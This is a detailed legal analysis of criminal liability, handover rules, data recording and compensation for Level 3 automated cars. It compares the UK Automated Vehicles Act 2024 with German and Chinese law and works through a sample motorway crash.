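Senior managers may also be criminally liable for offences involving safety information. Under French law, by contrast, the manufacturer or its agent is liable for the fine when a system commits a driving offence while in control. The Law Commissions preferred regulation because they wanted the regulator and the entity to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. This seems the better choice for a software fault shared by every car of a model, since a speeding fine would cost a large company almost nothing. However, it depends on the regulator being willing to act, and suspending thousands of cars because one ran a red light would rarely be proportionate.

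A suspension also affects the people using the cars, because a suspended car no longer counts as authorised when a court decides who was a user-in-charge. Someone could therefore lose their protection halfway along a motorway, but section 51 prevents this if they could not reasonably have been expected to know of the suspension.

### Who counts as a user-in-charge

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines the user-in-charge in section 46. An individual has this status if:

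- the vehicle is authorised and has an authorised user-in-charge feature
- that feature is engaged
- the individual is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it.

Someone watching a film in the driver's seat meets the definition of a user-in-charge, but a passenger beside them does not. The Act has separate rules for features that need no user-in-charge, such as those of a robotaxi, and requires a licensed operator to oversee their journeys.

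The Law Commissions first suggested that a user-in-charge could stand outside the vehicle if they remained in direct sight of it, for example while it parked itself. The Commissions dropped the idea after consultation. A person who has got out may turn their back and walk away, and a phone alert is a poor substitute for lights, sounds and vibrations inside the car.

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver under all other legislation, so existing duties on drivers still apply. It does not attribute the car's behaviour to them when they did not cause it. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat loses that status and its immunity, but remains a driver in law until someone else takes their place or the feature disengages. They may also commit a new offence of using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, which carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle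 kills someone.

### What a transition demand must achieve

Section 7 defines a transition demand as a demand that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a transition period, which starts with the demand. If a car must be able to issue one, the transport secretary must impose requirements designed to secure five results, so far as is reasonably practicable. R157 already covers most of them.

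| Section 7(3) | Nearest rule in R157 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people | A visual signal with a sound, a physical signal or both, and a physical signal within four seconds unless the car is stationary |
| The period is long enough to prepare to take control and then take it | Sufficient time, and at least ten seconds before an ordinary fallback stop |
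| The car continues to drive itself safely and legally during the period | The system keeps driving |
| The car alerts the user when the period ends | The warning changes when the fallback stop begins |
| The car deals safely with a user who fails to take over | The minimum risk manoeuvre |

The rule on perception could require more than R157 does. The Law Commissions noted that about one person in six has a hearing impairment, which does not prevent them from driving a car. Under R157, a demand may begin with a light and a chime. A deaf user reading a book might notice neither and could lose the first four seconds of the transition period. British rules could prevent this by requiring a vibration from the start.

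The alert at the end of the period exists because the user becomes legally answerable for the car at that moment and should know it. The alert has no close equivalent in the reasoning behind R157.

Consultees disagreed most about what the car should do if the user failed to respond. A substantial minority wanted to authorise only cars that could stop outside an active lane. The Law Commissions thought this unrealistic, since some British motorways use every lane for traffic and even a human driver may have nowhere else to stop. They expected the car, at a minimum, to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. They also wanted the entity to disclose how often users were likely to miss a demand. They suggested that a connected road system could close the lane behind the car immediately.

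### Immunity while the car is driving itself

Under section 47, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven. Section 54 confirms that this immunity covers dangerous driving, careless driving and the related offences of causing death or serious injury. The immunity also covers the car's use of its lights and signals. If an ALKS misses a temporary sign and drives at 70 mph through roadworks with a 50 mph limit, a user-in-charge who is watching a film is not guilty of speeding.

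The Law Commissions considered this immunity essential. The law firm DAC Beachcroft told them that without it, users would feel they had to watch the road for fear of prosecution, which would defeat much of the purpose of automated driving. The immunity also covers penalty charges, but it does not determine who compensates an injured person.

### Taking over when something has already gone wrong

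In the roadworks example, suppose the user looks up, sees the sign and takes the wheel at 70 mph. They are now the driver and are speeding. Braking at 3 m/s², they need about three seconds to slow to 50 mph. A speeding offence does not require proof of careless driving, so without a special rule the user would commit one by correcting the car's mistake.

Section 47(3) protects a person after they take over if the offence results from something the car did earlier and does not also result from the person's substandard driving. The standard is what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The user is protected for those three seconds, but probably not if they carry on at 70 mph for another minute.

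The Law Commissions originally proposed a narrower defence, for cases where a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council objected that this set too high a standard, because even good drivers do not always drive equally well. Other respondents described someone who looks up from another activity, sees an imminent collision and grabs the wheel. Their best effort may be worse than that of a driver who was already concentrating, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to improve it. The Law Commissions accepted these arguments and widened the defence.

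In December 2025 the Department for Transport said the immunity applies where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided" the offence, which is close to the test that the Law Commissions abandoned. The Act's wording is more generous to the user, because someone who brakes a second later than an ideal driver may still have driven as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

How generous the protection is will depend on the words "in the circumstances". A court could compare the user with a driver who had been watching the road all along, or with one who had looked up two seconds earlier. The Law Commissions' reasoning clearly supports the second comparison, since they cited research showing that people find it hard to re-engage with driving. But the protection also requires a causal link to something the car did. In the simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to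 40 seconds to steady their steering. A user who drifts into the next lane half a minute after an orderly handover may therefore have no immunity, even if the long period of automated driving explains the drift.

### When the transition period runs out

The immunity does not cover acts after the car has issued a transition demand "in accordance with authorisation requirements" and the transition period has ended. The Department for Transport explains that the user-in-charge then becomes responsible for the outcome of not taking back control when properly asked.

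Missing the demand is not an offence in itself. The Law Commissions thought that a user who fell asleep and missed it could be guilty of stopping unnecessarily on the carriageway, and perhaps of careless or even dangerous driving, if the car stopped in a live motorway lane. If the car parked itself safely and legally at the roadside, there would be no offence.

The Law Commissions wanted the penalty to depend on the consequences so that the law would become more lenient as cars got better at stopping. The drawback is that two people who behave identically may face very different charges because only one bought a car that can reach the hard shoulder. Criminal law often punishes the same carelessness more severely when it causes more harm, but here the difference may come from a design choice the user knew nothing about.

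Section 48(2) restores the immunity if the offence results from the car breaching the requirements for dealing safely with a missed demand. The regulator's authorisation determines what counts as a breach. If it permits a controlled stop in the lane, a user who sleeps through the demand has no immunity for that stop, but does have immunity if the car instead swerves across two lanes.

The main outcomes are as follows.

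| What happens | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|
| The car drives dangerously during the transition period | Yes |
| The user takes over in time, but the car has already entered a one-way street the wrong way | Yes, if the user then drives as well as one could reasonably expect |
| The period ends without a response and the car stops as authorised | No |
| The period ends without a response and the car fails to make the safe stop required of it | Yes, for offences that result from this failure |
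| The car issues a demand that does not meet the authorisation requirements | Yes, because the demand does not end the immunity |

A user who loses the immunity is not automatically guilty, since the prosecution must still prove the offence. That may be difficult, because section 49 prevents a court from treating the car's behaviour as the user's when the user did not in fact bring it about. Prosecutors would presumably argue that the user brought about the stop by failing to take over, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

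AXA UK asked for an explicit exemption for users who miss a demand because of a proven health emergency, such as a heart attack. According to the Law Commissions, existing law usually produces the right result, because drivers have a defence if an unforeseeable medical emergency leaves them unable to drive. But they found the rules behind that result complex and uncertain, and the rules differ between Scotland and England and Wales. Sections 46 to 52 contain no separate medical defence.

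### Parking, tolls and tampering

Section 48 contains further exceptions. A user who voluntarily leaves the car where it has stopped is responsible for any parking offence. A user is also responsible for unpaid tolls and charges, such as London's congestion charge, even if the car chose the route.

The remaining exception is for tampering. The user loses the immunity if the feature is operating outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or knew that someone else had. The Law Commissions gave the example of a user who blows a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that the car will drive itself in freezing weather.

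The Law Commissions rejected a broader exception based on French law, which protects the driver only if they engaged the system in compliance with its terms of use. Under such an exception, manufacturers could write ever longer terms to avoid responsibility, and a user might have to decide whether the rain was moderate or heavy. The Law Commissions wanted the self-driving system not to engage in conditions it could not handle. This largely avoids the problem that the Bundesrat identified in Germany, where the manufacturer's description of the intended use helps to determine the driver's duties.

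The tampering exception is narrower than the Law Commissions recommended. They wanted the immunity to end whenever a user deliberately interfered with how the system worked. Under the Act, tampering ends the immunity only if the car is also operating outside its authorised locations and circumstances. Someone who fools the driver-monitoring camera on an authorised motorway in good weather might therefore keep the immunity, unless the authorisation lists an available driver among the required circumstances. It would be sensible for authorisations to do so.

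### Who must prove what

A person who relies on the immunity in criminal proceedings must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended after a valid demand. English courts normally require defendants to prove such matters on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the prosecution has to meet.

The burden is lighter for someone who admits missing the demand but argues that the car then failed to stop safely. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception for an unsafe stop does not apply.

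This lighter burden is fair, because an ordinary motorist cannot be expected to prove that software breached a technical requirement. It is less clear why the motorist should have to prove that a demand was invalid, which can be just as technical. A deaf user who felt no vibration would have to show that the car had not produced one, using records they may not have. Section 51 also does not specify who must prove whether someone's driving after a handover fell below the required standard.

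### The duties that remain

A user-in-charge must be ready to become a driver, so they need a suitable licence and must not be disqualified or over the limit for alcohol or drugs. The Department for Transport adds that they must be awake and in the driving seat. They may not use a mobile phone, but they may use a built-in screen because it will switch off when the car issues a transition demand.

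The Law Commissions divided responsibility for other matters between the person and the car according to whether a task involves watching the road and working the controls.

| Subject | The car's task | The user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Stopping | Exchanging details and reporting the collision |
| Route | Keeping out of bus lanes and closed roads | Paying tolls and charges |
| Vehicle | Using the lights and indicators | Having insurance and keeping the car roadworthy |
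| Occupants and load | Driving safely with them on board | Securing the load and making sure children wear seat belts |

In *R v Crossman* (1986), a driver set off with an unsecured load, which fell and killed a pedestrian. The court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving. The Law Commissions wanted to punish such failures to prepare a vehicle just as severely at Level 3, but also to assure users that they could not be guilty of dangerous driving while the car drove itself. The Act therefore creates a separate offence of using an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state. The court must decide whether a competent and careful user would have seen the danger when they engaged the feature. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.

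The rule against sleeping has a weaker basis in the Act. The Law Commissions recommended making sleeping an offence and suggested doing so through regulations, which the government could repeal as systems improved. Sections 46 to 54 do not mention sleep. A court might decide that a sleeping person is not "in position to exercise control" and so is not a user-in-charge, but the phrase could equally refer to where the person is sitting. Clear regulations would be better than leaving drivers to find out in court whether they may sleep.

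The rules are also unsettled for other activities, such as reading a paperback, which the ban on hand-held devices does not cover. The Law Commissions proposed that the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, should list acceptable and unacceptable activities, because separate lists from each manufacturer would confuse people. They acknowledged that many drivers might never see the list. In a 2019 poll, a third of motorists said they had not read the Code since passing their test.

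### Whether a user should respond to obvious danger

In their first consultation, in November 2018, the Law Commissions asked whether a user who knows that someone may be seriously hurt, and makes no reasonable effort to prevent it, should be guilty of an offence. For example, the user might happen to look up and see someone lying in front of the car. The car has not detected the person, is edging forward and has not issued a transition demand.

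*Automated Vehicles* (2019), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, reports that 49 of the 126 respondents to the question supported the offence, 27 opposed it and 50 gave some other answer. Groups representing pedestrians and cyclists tended to support it because a timely intervention could save a life. McLaren Applied Technologies thought there was little point in having a user-in-charge without such a duty. Supporters disagreed about whether the offence should cover only users who knew of the danger, or also those who should have noticed it.

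Opponents argued that the offence would cause unsafe interventions. A user who has just looked up may misread the traffic and take control from a system that was about to brake. Insurers also feared that the offence would blur responsibility, since the car should have detected any danger obvious to a human. Direct Line Group said that users could be liable for a crash if they intervened wrongly, and guilty of a crime if they wrongly held back. The law firm Burges Salmon added that if only users who knew of a danger could be guilty, people would have a reason to be as inattentive as possible.

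By their third consultation, in December 2020, the Law Commissions had shifted their focus from what a user should do to how safe the feature was. They proposed that a feature should count as self-driving only if it was safe enough when the user responded to nothing but a clear and timely transition demand, and they compared this with four other approaches.

| Source | When the person must act without a demand | The Law Commissions' concern |
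|---|---|---|
| SAE, Level 3 | An evident failure, such as a burst tyre | Even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard |
| Germany | Obvious circumstances show that the conditions for use have ended | It is unclear what is obvious to someone who is not concentrating |
| France | A police order or an approaching emergency vehicle | The person may be deaf or listening to loud music |
| Australia, as proposed | A mechanical failure or an emergency vehicle | "Undue delay" is hard to assess |

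The Law Commissions suspected that lists of events users must respond to without a demand reflected what the systems could not do, rather than what an inattentive person could. A manufacturer whose car could not recognise an ambulance could make the user responsible for noticing it. Under the Commissions' approach, the car must either handle the ambulance or recognise that it cannot and issue a demand in time. The only exception was for events too unlikely to plan for, such as a meteor strike.

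A large majority of respondents agreed. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders supported the principle but warned against taking it too far, giving the example of a small fire inside the car that does not yet affect the driving system. The Law Commissions accepted that the user should respond to a fire, but saw this as separate from the task of driving.

Their recommendation is convincing for people who have not noticed the danger. The takeover experiments give little reason to think that someone absorbed in a film will reliably notice an unannounced hazard, let alone deal with it well. The recommendation also gives manufacturers a reason to build better detection. The argument is weaker for the user who has seen the person on the ground and needs only to brake. That user need not understand the surrounding traffic, and most people would think it wrong to do nothing.

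The Act contains no offence of failing to avert a known risk. In 2019 the Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, suggested that the existing Scottish offence of culpable and reckless conduct could cover extreme cases. Section 47 may now prevent this, because it protects the user from any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", and a defendant could argue that this includes running someone over. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument or find that the offence arose from the user's own deliberate inaction.

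The user may still intervene voluntarily, but then becomes the driver, with only the limited protection for problems that the car caused. The Act therefore leaves some of Direct Line's dilemma in place, because doing nothing is legally safer than trying to help and driving badly. The wider defence for drivers who have just taken over reduces this risk, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers supported a defence for that reason. A narrow duty to brake when the user knows that the car is about to injure someone would have dealt with the remaining cases, though prosecutors would have struggled to prove what the user had seen.

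### Progress towards implementation by the end of 2026

The Act became law in May 2024, but the government has not yet brought the user-in-charge's immunity into force. It has been aiming to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any vehicle.

The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding proactively to hazards, interacting safely with the emergency services and operating only within the system's limits. It requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. In workshops commissioned by the department, members of the public often found the phrase "careful and competent"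 ambiguous. The same phrase will define the standard for a user's driving after a handover.

The draft principles do not cover handover safety because they concern only whether the car can drive itself. The Department for Transport plans to address handovers elsewhere in the regulatory framework. Parliament could therefore approve the principles before anyone has set the length of the transition period, on which the user's immunity depends.

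The call for evidence that closed in March 2026 covered these missing rules. Besides seeking views on transition demands and evidence on how safely people can resume driving, questions 23 to 35 asked:

- whether users-in-charge should be allowed to do things that drivers may not
- whether users need special training, and how often
- how to tell users that a car's authorisation has changed
- what the rules would cost and what benefits they would bring.

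The Department for Transport was still describing the ideas in that document as "emerging thinking" three months after it closed, and planned a further consultation on the authorisation process. Much is therefore still to be decided before the second half of 2027.

Until then, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides a partial route. It requires the transport secretary to list vehicles that can safely drive themselves. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, a car approved under R157 should qualify if its design domain includes the United Kingdom. The agency reviews each case for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules, that the manufacturer has validated the system in Britain, and that investigators can download data from the DSSAD.

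Listing brings a car under the 2018 Act's insurance rules but does not give its driver the 2024 Act's immunity. The list probably includes no R157 cars, because Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their Level 3 systems without ever offering them in Britain. In June 2026 the Department for Transport confirmed that Britain had no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale.

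## Evidence, blame and compensation after a missed handover

After a crash near the end of a handover, a court has to work out whether the person or the system was driving, and whether the person should have taken over by then. R157 requires the car to record much of this in its DSSAD, but the recorded times may be off by a second. In Britain that second could decide whether the user has immunity. The error matters less to the injured person, because in both Germany and Britain a motor insurer will usually pay, whoever was driving.

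### What the recorder logs

The United Nations text requires the DSSAD to make an entry when:

- the driver activates the system
- the system switches off, with the reason (the off switch, steering, or a pedal pressed while holding the wheel)
- the system issues a transition demand, with the reason (such as an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure)
- a minimum risk manoeuvre begins
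- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- the car detects a collision, or a crash triggers its event data recorder, a separate device that stores data such as speed and braking
- a severe failure occurs
- the system abandons a lane change, or makes one shortly before a crash or emergency.

Each entry includes the date and the time to the second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version the car was running. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in the UN's impact tests and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation.

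These entries can show that the car demanded a takeover because of roadworks and that nobody responded, but not whether the driver was asleep, whether the warning grew stronger after four seconds, or what the sensors had detected. The list also has no separate reason for the most ordinary handover, in which an attentive driver takes the wheel. Manufacturers presumably log it as a steering override.

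R157 sets no minimum storage capacity. According to a footnote, a UN working party was considering 2,500 timestamps, enough for about six months of use at roughly 14 entries a day. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, subject to any legal duty to keep the older ones.

### What an error of one second can hide

R157 requires each timestamp to be accurate to within one second either way. The interval between a transition demand and a crash depends on two timestamps, so it could be wrong by up to two seconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 56 m. If Britain set a transition period of ten seconds, the error could be as much as a fifth of that period.

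| Recorded time from demand to crash | Possible true time | Had the ten seconds run out? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4–8 seconds | No |
| 9 seconds | 7–11 seconds | Uncertain |
| 10 seconds | 8–12 seconds | Uncertain |
| 14 seconds | 12–16 seconds | Yes |

This is the worst case. Both times come from the same recorder, so a clock that always ran one second fast would still give the right interval, but R157 does not require the error to be constant.

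When several entries share a timestamp, their order may still help, because the DSSAD must show which came first. If the car begins its fallback stop exactly when the transition period ends, and the stop is recorded before the collision, the period ended before the collision. But a manufacturer may have the car start the stop later, and R157 does not list the end of the transition period as an event to record. Britain could close this gap with little extra work by requiring an entry when the period ends, since the car will have to alert the user then anyway.

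The event data recorder can also reduce uncertainty about timing. Investigators must be able to retrieve the DSSAD entries for at least the 30 seconds before the recorder triggered, along with the recorder's own crash data. If the speed record shows that braking began four seconds before the impact, investigators can time the start of the fallback stop more precisely than the DSSAD's clock allows. Where privacy law forbids releasing the date and time, the DSSAD data must instead give the time between each entry and the recorder's trigger.

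In Britain, the user has to prove that the transition period had not ended, so any remaining doubt counts against them. If the only evidence is a recorded interval of exactly ten seconds, it is about equally likely that the period had or had not ended, and the user would probably fail. A German court has no fixed deadline to apply and has to decide whether the driver hesitated culpably, which a difference of one second will rarely settle. What the driver was doing matters more, so a passenger's testimony or the driver's phone records may be better evidence than the DSSAD data.

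### Who can obtain the data

R157 leaves access to the recorded data to national law. Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909) requires the car to store its satellite position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or the system develops a fault. The position is a useful addition because R157's list of data does not include it.

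Authorities that punish traffic offences may obtain these data on request, but only as far as the case requires. The keeper of a car involved in an accident must arrange for the data to reach anyone who needs them to bring or defend a resulting compensation claim. Accident researchers may receive anonymised data.

Putting the keeper in charge of disclosure is awkward, because the keeper is often the driver whom the data might incriminate. The time limits make this worse, because the data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident. If a car swerves and forces a motorcyclist off the road without touching the motorcycle, the DSSAD may record no collision, and the keeper may not realise that the longer period applies.

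Even if a car's data is kept for three years, it can be deleted before an injured person's time to sue runs out. German claims normally expire three years after the end of the year in which the injured person learned of the damage and who was responsible. Someone hurt in January 2027 could sue until the end of December 2030, but the data could be gone by January 2030. Keeping the data for four years would prevent this in most cases.

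In its comments on the 2017 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Bundesrat asked for vehicle approval to depend on meeting statutory minimum standards of data protection and security. Parliament instead let the transport ministry decide by ordinance how cars store the data, who must store it, and how to protect it when someone sells the car.

Britain has yet to settle how insurers will get the data. The Law Commissions recommended requiring whoever controls the data to disclose them to insurers where necessary to decide claims fairly and accurately. The 2024 Act lets the government require authorised self-driving entities to collect and share information, but the details depend on later rules. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, which closed in March 2026, had a separate part on insurance and asked about data throughout. Access matters to British insurers because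 an insurer that has paid a claim needs evidence that the car was faulty to recover the money from its manufacturer.

Independent inspectors will also investigate some incidents in Britain, much as existing bodies do for air, rail and marine accidents. They will look for causes without assigning blame. Their work could explain why a system failed to recognise roadworks, which a DSSAD cannot do, but they are unlikely to examine every minor collision.

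### Who pays in Germany

Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, examines liability for self-driving vehicles under Germany's Road Traffic Act, product liability law and general tort law. An injured person will normally start with the Road Traffic Act because it makes the keeper pay without proof of fault.

Under section 7, the keeper must pay compensation for any death, injury or property damage caused by the operation of the car. Force majeure is a defence, but a sleeping driver or a software fault would not qualify. In practice, the keeper's compulsory insurer pays. It therefore makes little difference to the victim whether the driver or the system was in control.

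The driver is also liable under section 18 unless they can show that the damage was not their fault. If a DSSAD record shows that no takeover demand came before the crash, or that the driver took over after two seconds, the driver has a good defence unless they missed something obvious. A driver who fainted without warning should also escape liability, but the keeper would still have to pay.

The Road Traffic Act caps both kinds of liability, at a higher level for automated driving.

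| Damage from one accident | Ordinary car | Damage caused by use of an automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries, in total | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property, in total | €1 million | €2 million |

If the claims exceed the cap, each claimant's payment shrinks in proportion. Suppose a car hits a coach and the injuries come to €12 million. The passengers would receive 83% of their losses if the automated system caused the crash, and 42% if it did not. They could claim the rest under general tort law, which has no such cap, but only by proving that someone was at fault. Automated driving probably needs the higher cap because a driver who was allowed to look away may not have been at fault, which may leave the victims with only the capped claim.

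The higher cap applies to damage caused "on account of" the use of the automated system. It clearly applies if the system was steering. If the driver took the wheel a second before the crash, lawyers could argue either way, and the outcome could change the compensation for very serious injuries by €5 million.

The person in the driver's seat has the weakest claim. Under section 8, the keeper's strict liability does not cover people who were working in the operation of the car, which normally includes the driver. Someone using an ALKS is still a driver under section 1a. The Act makes no exception for a driver who is lawfully watching a film, although that person is arguably not working in the operation of the car. So if the system steers into a barrier during the film, a passenger can claim from the keeper's insurer but the driver probably cannot. Unless the driver has separate accident cover,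 they must claim from the manufacturer.

That claim requires a defect, which is hard to prove in software. The European Union's *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a directive on liability for defective products, should make defects easier to prove. According to *Product liability extended*, by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), the new rules treat software and AI systems as products, abolish liability ceilings and require companies to disclose evidence. Germany's existing product liability law caps a manufacturer's liability for injuries at €85 million.

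Under the directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. For example, an ALKS that began an ordinary fallback stop seven seconds after the takeover demand would break R157's ten-second rule, and someone injured as a result might not have to explain what was wrong with the code.

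Germany has until 9 December 2026 to adopt these rules. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, replaces the product liability act of 1989. *Germany*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, reported that the bill had its first reading in parliament on 4 March 2026 and that the new act was due to take effect on the deadline. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. The Level 3 cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW had already sold therefore stay under the old rules.

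### Who pays in Britain

Section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable for the resulting damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The car need only have been a partial cause, and the victim does not have to prove that the user was careless or that the car was defective.

Unlike Germany's strict liability, this rule covers the person in the driver's seat, so a user whose car drives itself into a barrier can claim from their own motor insurer. The rule does not require the insurer to pay for damage to the automated car itself, and the insurer can reduce a payment to someone who was partly to blame for their own injuries. It owes nothing to a person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was not appropriate. The policy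 may also exclude or limit cover for an insured person who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

After paying, the insurer can recover the money under section 5 from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer or another driver. The technical dispute is then between companies that can afford experts, and the injured person does not have to wait for the result. Recovery from the manufacturer is not automatic, because British product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 directive and it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. If a claim is worth £3,000 and the expert evidence would cost £20,000, the insurer will probably not pursue the manufacturer and will pass the loss on through premiums.

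The 2018 Act also leaves open a difficult question about causation. An automated car that brakes gently for good reason may be involved in a crash without having caused it. Its insurer could then refuse to pay, and the victim would have to claim against the other driver in the usual way.

### China's draft traffic law

China is considering a different division of responsibility. In late August, legislators began their first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on automated vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, described the draft as moving liability to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active.

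Article 97 in *Draft Revision*, the unofficial English translation, makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for dealing with a traffic violation that occurs while the automated function is active. According to the accompanying *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, a company that thinks the function had nothing to do with the violation must prove it. The draft does not mention SAE levels, but it defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the whole driving task within its design conditions, which seems to include Level 3.

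The chapter contains no similar rule for compensation. Compulsory insurance would pay first, up to its limit. In a crash between motor vehicles, the party at fault would pay the rest, and the manufacturer of a defective vehicle would be liable under the general law. The draft does not specify whether the driver or the manufacturer is the party at fault when the system was driving.

Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, said in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* that they did not fully address civil, product or criminal liability and left liability during a handover unresolved. Zheng also warned that carmakers could deactivate a system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability, and wanted clearer rules on how long they must store data. The risk of tampering is a serious weakness in a law that depends on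 whether the system was active, because the company with the most to lose may also control the record.

### One crash under German and British law

Suppose an ALKS car travelling at 100 km/h issues a transition demand. The driver has fallen asleep and does not respond. After ten seconds and 278 m, the car starts to brake at 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on, and would stop 6.9 seconds and 96 m later. Fourteen seconds after the demand, when the car has slowed to 42 km/h, another car hits it from behind. A passenger in the other car breaks a leg.

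If the car behind was also travelling at 100 km/h, it was at most 32 m away when the braking began (½ × 4 × 4²). That is a gap of about 1.2 seconds, so its driver was following too closely and is probably at least partly to blame.

Now change the facts. In each of the following variations, the driver is awake and has been watching a film, and someone in another vehicle is hurt:

- Six seconds after the demand, the driver has looked up but not yet taken the wheel. The system drifts out of its lane and hits a car alongside.
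- Nine seconds after the demand, the driver panics, grabs the wheel and swerves into a car in the next lane.
- The car approaches roadworks, which its manual excludes, and issues no demand. The driver sees the cones and goes back to the film, and the car hits a works van.

The table assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the car is authorised in Britain with a ten-second transition period.

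| Crash | Driver's offence in Germany | User's offence in Britain | Who pays in Germany | Who pays in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response, hit from behind at 14 seconds | Probably negligent bodily harm | Possibly careless driving | Insurers of both cars | Insurers of both cars, if both helped to cause the crash |
| System drifts at 6 seconds | Probably none | None | Keeper's insurer, then perhaps the manufacturer | Car's insurer under the 2018 Act, then perhaps the manufacturer |
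| Panicked takeover at 9 seconds | Possibly negligent bodily harm | Possibly careless driving | Keeper's insurer | Car's insurer, probably under ordinary motor insurance rules |
| Visible roadworks, no demand | Probably negligent bodily harm | None | Keeper's insurer, then perhaps the manufacturer | Car's insurer under the 2018 Act, then perhaps the manufacturer |

In Germany, the driver who slept through the takeover request has breached the duty to stay ready. Causation is fairly easy to show, because a driver who took over would have had no reason to brake to a stop in the lane. The other driver's mistake does not remove the sleeping driver's fault. Negligent bodily harm carries a fine or up to three years in prison, though a long sentence would be unlikely here.

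In Britain, the user's immunity ended four seconds before the impact. Even if both timestamps were wrong by one second, the ten seconds would have run out before the impact. The user could face a charge of careless driving, or of causing serious injury by careless driving if the court regards the broken leg as serious enough. The prosecution would still have to show that the user, and not just the car, caused the dangerous braking. A charge of stopping unnecessarily would not apply because the car had not yet stopped.

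The passenger should receive compensation in either country. In Germany, the passenger can claim from the keeper of either car, and the keepers then divide the cost under section 17 according to how far each car caused the damage. German courts usually infer that a driver who runs into the car ahead was following too closely or not paying attention, so the keeper of the car behind may bear most of the cost. In Britain, the ALKS car's insurer might argue that the driver behind was the only cause. That would be hard to argue if the ALKS car had braked in a live lane only because its user was asleep.

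If the car crashes six seconds after the takeover demand begins, the British user is immune because the system is still responsible for the driving. The German driver probably has a defence too. Some distracted drivers in Vogelpohl and colleagues' study needed that long just to reach the wheel and pedals, so a driver who is still getting ready at six seconds has hardly hesitated. The manufacturer should ultimately bear the civil claim, because R157 requires the system to keep driving safely during the demand.

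When a person panics and swerves during a takeover, Germany and Britain both treat them as the driver once they have taken the wheel. A German court may excuse a wrong reaction to a sudden danger that the driver did not create, but the driver has to be ready for a transition demand. Britain's protection for people who take over after the car has made a mistake is unlikely to help, because if the car issued a proper demand and was driving normally, it is hard to point to anything it did that caused the swerve.

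The takeover also affects whether the user is compensated for their own injuries. Had the British user waited and the system caused the crash, their insurer would have had to compensate them. If their own swerve was the sole cause, ordinary motor insurance compensates other people but not the user. The DSSAD should show which happened, because it logs the steering override and the collision in order. It would also show whether the car had tried to suppress the swerve.

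The two laws differ most when the system reaches roadworks and issues no takeover demand. The German driver knew that the conditions for using the system had ended and had to take over at once. The British user had no such duty and is immune, even though they saw the cones. The DSSAD has no record of a demand in either case, so it cannot help a German court decide whether the roadworks were obvious or whether the driver saw them. Dashboard camera footage would be more useful. The British insurer would have a strong case against the manufacturer, since a system that misses visible roadworks has failed to do what it was authorised to do.

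### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside. Elish argued that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because blame falls on the nearest human even when that person had little control. One of Elish's examples was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

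The panicked takeover fits this description best. The driver had full legal control for perhaps a second, after a long period when the law allowed them to look away, and had probably not yet understood the traffic. Yet both countries may prosecute the driver for the swerve, and neither has a clear way to blame the manufacturer if the takeover demand met the rules.

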